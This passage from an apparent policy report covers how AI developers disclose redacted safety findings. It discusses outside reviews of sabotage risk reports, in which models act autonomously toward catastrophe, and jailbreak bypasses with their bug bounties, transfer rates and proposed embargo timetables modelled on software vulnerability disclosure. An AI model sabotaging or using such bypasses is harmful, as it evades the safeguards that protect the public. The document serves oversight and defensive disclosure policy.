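The companies' policies also differ. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) found that OpenAI's policy allows redaction or summary to protect safety or intellectual property, and that Google DeepMind reserves some disclosures about unmitigated risks for governments or other organisations. A good rule would require developers to explain each gap to the public, as California does, and to give the regulator an unredacted copy, as the EU does. In the United States, items 3 and 5 would stay on the developer's systems because of FOIA.

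### What outside reviewers have checked

Anthropic has gone further than these laws require by asking an outsider to comment on its redactions. Its 2025 pilot report covered the risk of sabotage, in which its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information.

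For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the public and restricted versions. It assessed what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers would know the rest of the text was intact.

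The fourth test produced the most useful result. Two redacted facts mattered to METR's conclusions. One was how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability from an earlier model to Opus 4, and the other was how Opus 4 differed from 4.1. METR agreed that the details should stay private but asked Anthropic to summarise them. The final version disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms, and included some details of the difference between the two models. Readers still couldn't check the estimate, but they knew that an outsider had used it.

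METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and published the questions because it couldn't publish the answers. A reviewer of the invented report could likewise publish their questions about the monitoring figures, so the public could see whether anyone had asked about business traffic.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same tests to five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would harm Anthropic somewhat and teach the public little, but that part of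 one passage could have been public.

These corrections are small, but they check whether each gap is described accurately, as Senate Bill 53 calls for. Anthropic also lets its internal stress-testing team and its wider technical staff read the redacted text, and asks reviewers inside and outside the company to comment on the redactions. A reviewer's statement applies to only one version of the text, though. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report.

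A check on redactions doesn't cover material that the developer never put in the report. Anthropic gave METR a lot of information about Opus 4.6 in private correspondence, and METR didn't assess whether the public report should have included it. METR did show where this information changed its mind. For example, it lowered the severity of one objection after learning, among other things, that staff had checked by hand the 4 per cent of training exercises on which an automated scan had failed.

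The gap was larger in METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February 2026 report's section on whether AI could automate research. METR found no redactions to comment on, yet the section relied substantially on private evidence, above all a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold.

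Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere that five of the 16 at first gave answers implying a higher risk, and it followed up with them. METR learned privately that one of the five never directly answered the question. It told Anthropic that the company's summary was inaccurate and expected a correction. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, and METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive information but not block a review.

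METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), on a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company's redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That statement meets the fourth test for all four companies, but it doesn't describe what kind of material is missing. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, by contrast, Sato listed in an online comment what METR had removed, including details of its checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

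Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, revealed an omission in its February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed its rating of the February risk from very low to low. METR hadn't reviewed the February sections on chemical and biological weapons, but a check of the redactions wouldn't have caught the omission, because neither the public nor the restricted version mentioned the gap.

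Anthropic also gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August draft omitted or over-redacted anything. The review criticised the complete redaction of one incident and argued that Anthropic could have given an abstracted account. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A company's own model isn't an independent reviewer, but comparing a draft with internal records is the right kind of check, and one that outsiders can rarely do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that it had not, and said his favourable view of the report depended on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst.

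### Model sentences for items 3 to 7

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives informative public detail about some aspects of its safeguards but not others. Anthropic disclosed that it pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a bypass that works across many dangerous questions), and that more than 100 a month on average had taken part since May 2025. Readers can use those numbers to judge the effort. But Anthropic wrote only that bypasses found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", which could mean a week or four months. The seventh entry in its list of ways an attacker might get help is only the word "redacted".

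The next table gives two versions of a public sentence for each item in the invented report that contains protected details. Figures that don't appear in earlier sections are also invented.

| Item | Empty version | Informative version |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Classifier settings | "Our advanced classifier reliably blocks dangerous requests." | "In May the classifier blocked 1,940 of 2,000 dangerous test requests, and wrongly blocked 30 of 10,000 harmless ones. The requests came from every language in which we offer the model, in proportion to its use. We have removed the settings." |
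| 4. Red-team effort and results | "Experts tested the model extensively and found few problems." | "Thirty testers spent 2,000 hours and found two bypasses. They knew only what an ordinary user can learn." |
| 5. Unfixed bypass | "We continue to work on remaining issues." | "One of the two bypasses still worked on 1 June. The regulator has placed it in the higher of two severity bands. The lead reviewer has tested it." |
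| 6. Fixed bypass | "We quickly resolved the other issue." | "We closed the other bypass 11 days after a tester reported it. Testers then spent 100 hours trying to get around the fix and failed." |
| 7. Monitoring and response time | "We monitor for misuse and act promptly." | "From January to May, staff suspended 140 accounts that our monitoring had flagged, on average six hours after the flag. We have removed the share of traffic that we monitor, which the lead reviewer has seen." |

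The sentence on item 3 reports what the classifier achieves without describing how it works. If the developer had tested only the languages the classifier covers, the 97 per cent figure would be accurate but misleading. A test across all languages includes the gaps in the average without revealing where they are. The figure for harmless requests is also important, because a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly on the dangerous ones.

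Item 7 is the hardest to write. "We monitor all use of our own app" is true, but most readers would take it to mean that the developer monitors everything. Adding the figure for business traffic would correct that impression but also help attackers. In the informative version, the developer therefore gives neither figure and states that one is missing. The words "that our monitoring had flagged" also keep readers from taking the six hours to mean that staff catch every suspicious account. The lead reviewer's public verdict should not single out monitoring, because a bad verdict on it would reveal nearly as much as the figure.

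Reviewers must then assess the five sentences together. Suppose they estimate that disclosing a serious open bypass would add 4 successes per 1,000 attackers, the red-team totals 1, and the other sentences 2 in total. The sum is 7, under the limit of 10 used earlier. But items 4 and 5 probably interact, because a patient group could learn from the totals how long a search might take and from item 5 that there is something to find. If that added another 4, the sum would be 11, over the limit. The developer could then remove the severity band until it had fixed the bypass. It should still disclose that a bypass is open, since nobody can judge item 8 without knowing that.

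### Signs that a summary misleads

Readers of a public summary usually can't see the restricted version, but they can look for these signs:

- A number comes without its scope. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents, members of Congress asked which period, models and types of test the figure covered, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Without those answers nobody can tell whether three is the full count.
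- The developer describes one route into the model in detail and doesn't mention others, such as contractors, business customers or its own staff.
- A statement that everyone agreed doesn't disclose how many people the developer asked, what answers they could choose or whether anyone changed an answer later. In Anthropic's survey, the lowest risk that staff could choose was "<50% chance".
- The label on a gap is vague or doesn't match the surrounding text. "Public safety" is a plausible reason to remove a bypass, but less so for the number of people on the monitoring team.
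- The conclusion depends on a passage that readers can't see, and no outsider has confirmed what it contains.
- The developer quotes a reviewer's agreement and leaves out the reviewer's reasons. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but considered the report's own evidence inadequate, so quoting only the agreement would give the wrong impression.
- The summary has no date, or it predates a change to the model or its classifier.
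- The developer calls a safeguard "robust" or "industry-leading" and never reports a test that it failed.

The lead reviewer can also check whether the public version states its findings more confidently than the restricted one. If the developer's staff wrote "probably acceptable, unless the open bypass spreads" and the public reads "acceptable", the summary has changed the finding, even if every redaction is justified.

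A regulator could also test the summary before approving it by asking several people who hadn't seen the restricted report to read the summary and write down how many bypasses were open, how hard the testers had looked and which parts of the service the developer monitored. The summary leaves out which parts are monitored, so the correct answer to the last question would be that they can't tell. If most of them wrote "all of it", the developer would have to rewrite item 7.

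## Setting a release date: embargoes on software flaws

The public summary of the invented safeguard report leaves out how the open bypass (item 5) works, because the method would help attackers while the bypass stays open. Someone has to decide when to publish the method. Software-security researchers have made this decision for thousands of flaws in operating systems, browsers and phones, using embargoes that usually end on a date everyone involved knows from the start.

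### From private report to joint publication

The standard procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteer project that maintains the software, known as the vendor. The vendor acknowledges the report, then reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and tests it. On an agreed day the vendor releases the fix with a public notice, and the finder publishes a technical account. *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, a guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, says vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours.

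A finder who gets no answer, or whose flaw affects many vendors, can ask CERT/CC to coordinate. Its staff first try to verify the report. As CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains, they may decline a valid case because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept it, they plan to publish 45 days after they first try to contact the vendor, or on another date they negotiate with the finder.

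During those weeks, CERT/CC shares the report with people it trusts who can help solve the problem. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, these people can include vendors whose products are not vulnerable, outside experts, and operators of critical infrastructure who may be at risk. If the vendor disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement as well. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer disagrees with the lead reviewer.

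CERT/CC (2000) introduced the 45-day limit on 9 October 2000, and it applies whether or not the vendor has a fix. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC said it would still not publish exploits, which are code that shows how to use a flaw. That compromise works when a flaw can be described without revealing the attack, but for item 5 a clear description of the bypass is all an attacker needs.

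### Four clocks

Three other schemes have different limits. Project Zero is a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The Linux distributors' list is a private mailing list for organisations that package the Linux operating system for users. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of products with digital elements, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026.

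| Scheme | Limit | Who learns of the flaw | What can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | The public | Attacks or an especially serious threat shorten it; a fix that needs changes to a standard or a core part of an operating system lengthens it |
| Project Zero | 90 days for the vendor to release a fix, then 30 more before the details appear | The public | It falls to 7 days if attackers already use the flaw; a vendor can get up to 14 extra days by committing to a fix within them |
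| Linux distributors' list | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | List members, then the public | The rules allow no extension |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix is available for a final report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The clock starts only when the maker learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw |

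If a vendor misses Project Zero's deadline, the team publishes the flaw's details without waiting for a fix. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date. According to its disclosure FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), they did so for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, 2,131 flaws had gone through the deadline system, and Project Zero had published 95 of them without a fix available to users.

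The team argues that those 95 publications did little harm. A typical report describes one part of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. Vendors also usually release a fix soon after missing the deadline. This is a reasonable defence of publishing software flaws, but it does not apply to item 5, which is a complete method.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical detail. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers who use its chips build that fix into their own updates. With an early notice, those companies know to ask for the fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project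 Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with deadlines on 28 January.

Willis reasons that the notice does not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software contains flaws. The same is true of AI models, and deployers would benefit from the warning much as phone makers do. But a notice about an AI model can alarm officials and customers far more than one about a phone, so developers have a reason to resist it.

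The Linux list keeps its limit short, at 14 days, because it has many members, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft. For flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* tells finders to approach the kernel's own security team first and wait for a fix. The 14 days are then for preparing updates, after the hardest work is done. Members tend to use most of that time. Three embargoes that Openwall recorded in early 2026 lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days.

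A short limit can also keep people from using the list. Solar Designer (2023), the security researcher who runs it, quoted Johannes Segitz of the Linux company SUSE, who complained that people shared information privately first and told the list only near the end of the embargo. Solar Designer accepted that 14 days might not be enough for some flaws, especially those in processors. He was glad that almost none of the processor flaws had come to the list, and put that down to luck.

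The European deadlines instead apply to reports sent to authorities, and the act sets no fixed date for publishing the flaw. A national team can also delay passing a report to its counterparts for security reasons. It is uncertain whether a bypass counts as a flaw under the act, and the US information-sharing act of 2015 has the same problem. The 24-hour warning is still a good model for item 5, because a regulator could use it to protect deployers long before anyone had a fix.

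### How the Spectre and Meltdown embargo failed

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in how modern processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need. A malicious program could use the flaws to read data it should not have been able to access, such as passwords. Together they affected most computers, phones and cloud servers.

Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Fixing them required changes to processors' internal software, operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Project Zero waived its usual deadline, and the embargo lasted 216 days, the longest exception in its records.

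The companies could not hide the repair work because Linux developers make their changes in public. In late 2017, outsiders noticed a large, hurried change to the kernel with little explanation of its purpose. On 2 January, the technology site The Register reported that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. Google and the other companies published the next day, six days early, while some of their partners were still preparing updates.

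Many organisations that needed to act had not known about the flaws. Smaller cloud companies and some free operating-system projects learned of them from the news. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, complained later that year that Intel had told Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu's maker separately, forbidden them to talk to each other, and left out Debian. Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team because it knew of no attacks. CERT/CC had not been told either. It first advised the public to replace the affected processors, but soon withdrew that advice.

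Despite the long embargo, Intel had to ask customers to stop installing some of its first updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

Project Zero now usually refuses to share its reports with third parties, citing leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. This approach is simpler than a regulator's can be, because Project Zero reports to one vendor and leaves the responsibility to that vendor. When a flaw affects a whole industry, somebody has to choose who is included in the embargo, and a company making that choice will tend to pick its largest customers.

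A longer embargo gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves, even if nothing leaks. More than one research team independently found Meltdown and Spectre in the same year, so attackers could have found them too. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each week that someone else discovers a particular flaw. The chance that someone has found it is then about 10 per cent after 14 days, 48 per cent after 90 days and 79 per cent after 216 days. The weekly figure is invented, and it could be much higher for a popular AI model, because many people try to get around its refusals out of curiosity or for money.

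### How a bypass differs from a software flaw

A software vendor can often correct the faulty code and show that the old attack no longer works. An AI developer usually has to retrain the model or its classifier, or change the settings, which lowers the attack's success rate but may also block harmless requests. A regulator therefore has to say in advance how low the success rate must be for the flaw to count as fixed, and how many refusals of harmless requests it will accept.

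Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing details because users need time to install the update. An AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the classifier for everyone at once, so it needs no waiting period for its own app. Cloud hosts that run their own copy of the classifier will still need time to update it.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) measured how often bypasses developed on small, freely available models also worked on commercial ones. The bypasses worked up to 84 per cent of the time against OpenAI's models of that period and about 2 per cent of the time against one of Anthropic's. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are no guide to current ones, but the gap supports testing a bypass on each rival's model before sharing it.

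The finder of a bypass may not be free to warn anyone. Developers often pay outsiders for bypasses through bug-bounty programmes that impose secrecy terms. When OpenAI invited researchers in 2025 to look for bypasses on biological questions in its ChatGPT agent, a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Secrecy makes sense while a bypass works, but an agreement without an end date lets the developer leave the bypass open indefinitely and prevents the finder from telling a rival whose model has the same weakness. CERT/CC and Project Zero set deadlines because vendors had used this kind of freedom to delay fixes.

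A regulator could allow secrecy terms in bounty contracts if the terms always let the finder report to the regulator, ended on the regulator's release date, and did not cover anything the finder knew before joining. The last condition matches the one suggested earlier for outside reviewers.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure system for AI. Finders would use a standard report form, developers would run broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans, and a coordination centre would send each report to every company it might affect. If a finder told only one developer about a weakness that five shared, the centre would pass the report to the other four. The centre would also hold a collection of working bypasses, so the limits on readers in item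 5 would have to apply to its staff.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, an earlier proposal by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), covers dangerous abilities in AI models. People who find evidence of such an ability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass important reports to "defenders" in agencies and companies. In one hypothetical example, a model turns out before release to be good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use it to strengthen critical infrastructure before others have access to similar models. The embargo protects other people's computers while their owners repair them, even though the developer may have nothing to fix in the model.

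O'Brien and colleagues found broad agreement among the experts they interviewed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. They warned that companies afraid of liability might flood the coordinator with reports, while others might stay silent because they doubted that the law protected them.

Anthropic tried something similar with its Mythos model in April 2026, giving it first to 12 technology and finance firms so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The programme, called Glasswing, then added about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, and that trust suffered when officials learned Anthropic had added about 50 others. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Meanwhile, foreign governments and companies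 outside the programme were asking to join. Like Intel in 2017, Anthropic had to choose between admitting more organisations, which made the secret harder to keep, and leaving some unprepared.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners, but has much stricter safeguards against cyber misuse. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards, and none of them found a universal bypass.

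Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a narrower one. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported.

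Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, and that it got no further details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Amodei had refused and that the government acted reluctantly.

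The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before Anthropic let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the directive did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

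Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said that the bypass had exposed routine defensive work, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report when Anthropic showed it to her and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

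Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the bypass minor, and the government has not published evidence that it was serious. Whoever was right, the process had several weaknesses. Nobody had agreed on how long Anthropic had to respond to Amazon's report. Officials acted before they and Anthropic had a shared written account of what the bypass did, and no neutral body was responsible for settling the disagreement. A few qualified testers with access to the model and the report might have settled it in 24 hours.

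The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

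Even if a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming that each attempt is independent. Anthropic said that the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitoring staff can also notice repeated attempts more easily. For a more serious bypass, though, a reviewer would need to know how many attempts the developer had made and what the successful ones produced. As a rule of thumb, if a bypass fails in all of *n* independent tests, its true success rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*, so testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1 per cent.

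### The clearinghouse and the severity scale

On 14 July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June executive order called for. It takes in reports of software flaws, uses AI to help check and rank them, and coordinates fixes. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone can submit a report, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, CERT/CC's existing online platform. Those who leave contact details can join the discussions with vendors, and the platform later publishes flaws and suggested remedies.

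GOLD EAGLE looks like the coordinator in the 2024 proposal, but it handles software flaws, and public posting would be the wrong last step for item 5. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to notify the government of significant bypasses. If the government wants those reports to go through GOLD EAGLE, it should set up a separate intake with fewer readers and a legal basis for refusing FOIA requests.

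Officials and developers would also need common words for how bad a bypass is. Software has such a standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and AI had none when the Fable dispute began. Anthropic has drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and invited criticism of it. Anthropic scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
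- On how many different attack tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. A bypass that scores zero on the first question is informational whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance when no fix is near or when another open finding makes the bypass much worse, but they cannot lower it. In the invented report, the low monitoring of business traffic (item 7) would be a reason to raise item 5's level.

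The first question compares a bypass with the tools available at the time, so the bypass's level can fall even if no one fixes it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have scored high. Today any scanner finds it, so the same answer would score zero. A regulator can use this as a reason for early release, since there is little point in hiding a method that only gives people what they can get elsewhere.

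A bypass that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero on the fourth question, so a successful embargo makes the bypass look less serious. A developer could then cite the low level to justify a delay, although a single leak would raise that level overnight. The regulator should score item 5 twice, once as it stands and once as if the method were already public, and set the deadline by the higher score.

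The draft covers only cyber misuse, and the companies writing it sell or host the models it will be used to judge. It could settle a dispute like the one in June only if outside testers did the scoring.

### A timetable for the two bypasses

The dates below continue the invented example. For item 6, the tester reported the bypass on 4 May and the developer closed it 11 days later. For item 5, the report came on 25 May.

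| Date | Item | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 6 | The developer closes the bypass, and testers begin trying to get around the fix |
| 25 May | 5 | The finder sends a written report to the developer, the regulator and the lead reviewer |
| 26 May | 5 | The developer confirms that it has the report, and the regulator gives the bypass a provisional severity score |
| 28 May | 5 | A cleared tester tries the method on rivals' public models; the regulator tells one or two named engineers at each affected company |
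| 1 June | 5 | The regulator announces that the model has an open bypass, when it received the report and when the deadline falls |
| 8 June | 5 | The developer must have a fix or a temporary measure, such as a stricter classifier |
| 14 June | 6 | The developer publishes a general account of the bypass; researchers who sign an agreement can read the method |
| 24 June | 5 | Deadline for a tested fix; without one, the regulator decides whether the model can stay on sale and publishes that decision |
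| 13 August | 6 | The developer publishes the method if it no longer works on any major model |
| 15 November | 6 | The regulator reviews whether the account of the fix must stay restricted |

Once the developer fixes item 5, the steps for item 6 apply, counted from the day of the fix. If the fix is on 12 June, a general account appears on 12 July and the method on 10 September.

The deadlines in the first two weeks are based on existing ones. The acknowledgement follows usual software practice, the announcement on day 7 follows Project Zero, and the temporary measure is due on the last day the Linux list would allow. Thirty days for a tested fix is tight but realistic for a large developer, since Anthropic had a new classifier in service 19 days after the directive. That is only one case, and Anthropic was under unusual pressure. A smaller developer might need longer, but it could keep the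 temporary measure in place while it worked on the fix.

The deadline on 24 June works differently from Project Zero's. Project Zero puts pressure on a slow vendor by publishing the flaw, but publishing item 5 would mostly harm the people attackers target. The regulator therefore publishes the fact that the deadline was missed and its own decision about the model, which puts pressure on the developer without revealing the method.

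Some events should change the dates:

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the bypass in an attack | The developer warns its deployers and the regulator within 24 hours, and the decision on suspension moves to the same day |
| The method appears in public | The regulator confirms it and gives defenders the full details at once |
| Weaker public models give the same help without a bypass | The method can come out early |
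| The developer says it won't fix the bypass | The regulator makes the 24 June decision immediately |
| The bypass still works on a rival's model | The method stays private for up to 90 more days |
| Testers find a way around the fix | The item counts as an open bypass again and gets a new 30-day deadline |
| Only retraining the whole model would fix the bypass | The regulator can grant another 30 days at a time, provided the temporary measure works |

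Secrecy still has some value after the first event, when one group is using the bypass, because most attackers don't know the method. Deployers should therefore still get only blocking instructions. After the second event, when the method is on a public forum, attackers already have it and secrecy mainly hinders defenders.

CERT/CC recommends treating disclosure deadlines as the start of a negotiation, while Project Zero had made only ten exceptions to its deadlines in about 2,100 cases. The regulator could combine the two approaches by negotiating the date when the method becomes public but keeping the date of its own decision fixed. Each extension would need a written reason, and the developer couldn't grant one to itself.

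The hardest case is a rival whose model still has the weakness after the extra 90 days. Continued secrecy would protect the rival's users but put no pressure on the rival to fix the weakness. The regulator should then apply the 30-day deadline to the rival, with the same public notice and the same power to suspend its model. A deadline can't help with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the method may have to stay restricted until those copies are too weak to matter.

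## Preventing use of the label to hide failures

The timetable for the two bypasses depends on the regulator announcing what went wrong. A developer could try to block the announcement by arguing that it would help attackers, and the developer would sometimes be right. Companies and officials have made the same argument about an explosion, a uranium spill and a dam. In each case they had a security reason, but the security label also covered facts that would have embarrassed the people who applied it.

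### Bayer's barge dock

On 28 August 2008, a runaway reaction at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers and threw a 5,000-pound vessel up to 50 feet, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* (2009). A tank about 80 feet from the blast could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The plant was the only US site that still stored MIC in large quantities.

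The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, planned to present its early findings to residents in March 2009. Bayer objected, arguing that its river barge dock brought its entire 400-acre site under the 2002 maritime security law (Himill, 2009). The Coast Guard uses that law to protect Sensitive Security Information (SSI) about ports and ships. The board cancelled the meeting while it assessed the claim.

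Documents that Bayer gave to a House subcommittee showed that the company's lawyer had advised staff to use the SSI label liberally and to strike any reference to equipment, piping or documents involving MIC or chlorine. Staff marked thousands of pages, including operator training records and reports of near misses. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012) is the record of the April 2009 hearing, where chief executive William Buckner admitted that Bayer had wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less MIC. He also pointed out that Bayer had given the investigators the documents, and that Coast Guard officials had agreed that the law might prevent the board from publishing some of them.

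The Coast Guard reviewed the board's presentation and cleared all of it for release except the time of day when workers moved MIC within the plant. By then, the board, which had 37 staff, had spent months on the dispute and had put its investigation of a fatal explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery on hold.

No known attack followed the disclosures. That August, Bayer announced it would cut its stock of MIC by 80 per cent, and in 2011 it gave up making the chemical. Residents therefore had good reason to want the debate Bayer had tried to prevent.

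### A uranium spill and a dam

On 6 March 2006, about nine gallons of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for Navy submarines. The solution could have started a nuclear chain reaction if enough of it had collected in one place. The plant closed for seven months. *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Physics Today, 2007) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then changed the company's licence and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing, but marked the notice "official use only", so the public did not know it could request one.

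The stamp came from a 2004 policy under which the NRC sealed every document on the two companies that handled highly enriched uranium, to protect information about naval fuel. CBS News reported that the policy covered more than 1,740 documents from the public archive, as well as papers about the policy itself. Some of the material concerned ordinary safety rather than the Navy.

The commissioners thought the leak serious enough to vote for an exception to the secrecy policy, so that their annual report to Congress could name the company. According to a New York Times article reprinted by Spacetime Curves (2007), Congress learned the name only because of the efforts of one commissioner, Gregory Jaczko. The Associated Press noticed the company's entry in the report and reported the policy in May 2007, more than a year after the leak. The NRC released the licence order in July after a congressional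 inquiry, and no known security harm followed. NRC (2007) noted that the order "does not identify current security issues".

The second NRC case is harder to judge. The Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina has three reactors 11 miles downstream from the Jocassee Dam. Two NRC documents about the risk of a flood from the dam were marked "official use only". One was an internal paper on why the plant could keep running through 2010, which conceded that the plant "does not appear to have adequate protection" against such a flood. The other was a formal dissent in which an NRC reviewer disputed the water levels that Duke Energy, the plant's owner, had assumed.

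*Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding*, by Perkins, Bensi and colleagues, assessed the danger that dam failures pose to reactors across the country. The NRC published the report with large parts blacked out, saying it wanted to protect infrastructure that could become a target (Claims Journal, 2012). Someone then leaked the full text to HuffPost.

One blacked-out passage contained an estimate that a large rock-fill dam like Jocassee had about a 1 in 3,600 chance of failing in any year, or about 1 in 180 over two decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that another passage described Duke's discovery that a dam failure could flood the plant and disable its power and safety equipment. HuffPost also reported, citing a separate NRC document, that Duke had wrongly calculated a much lower chance of failure, and that nearly three dozen other plants had used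 Duke's calculation as a guide. Duke maintained that Oconee was safe and that it had already reduced the flood risk.

The NRC had a real security concern, since telling people that breaching one dam could disable three reactors identifies a target. But knowing how likely the dam is to fail by itself doesn't help anyone breach it. By 2017 the NRC had published a separate study of Jocassee's failure rate, redacting only a cross-section diagram of the dam, which is the sort of detail an attacker could use. It kept the original redactions in the Perkins report even in a release years after the leak. No known attack has used the leaked text.

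### Airport computers and a blurred video

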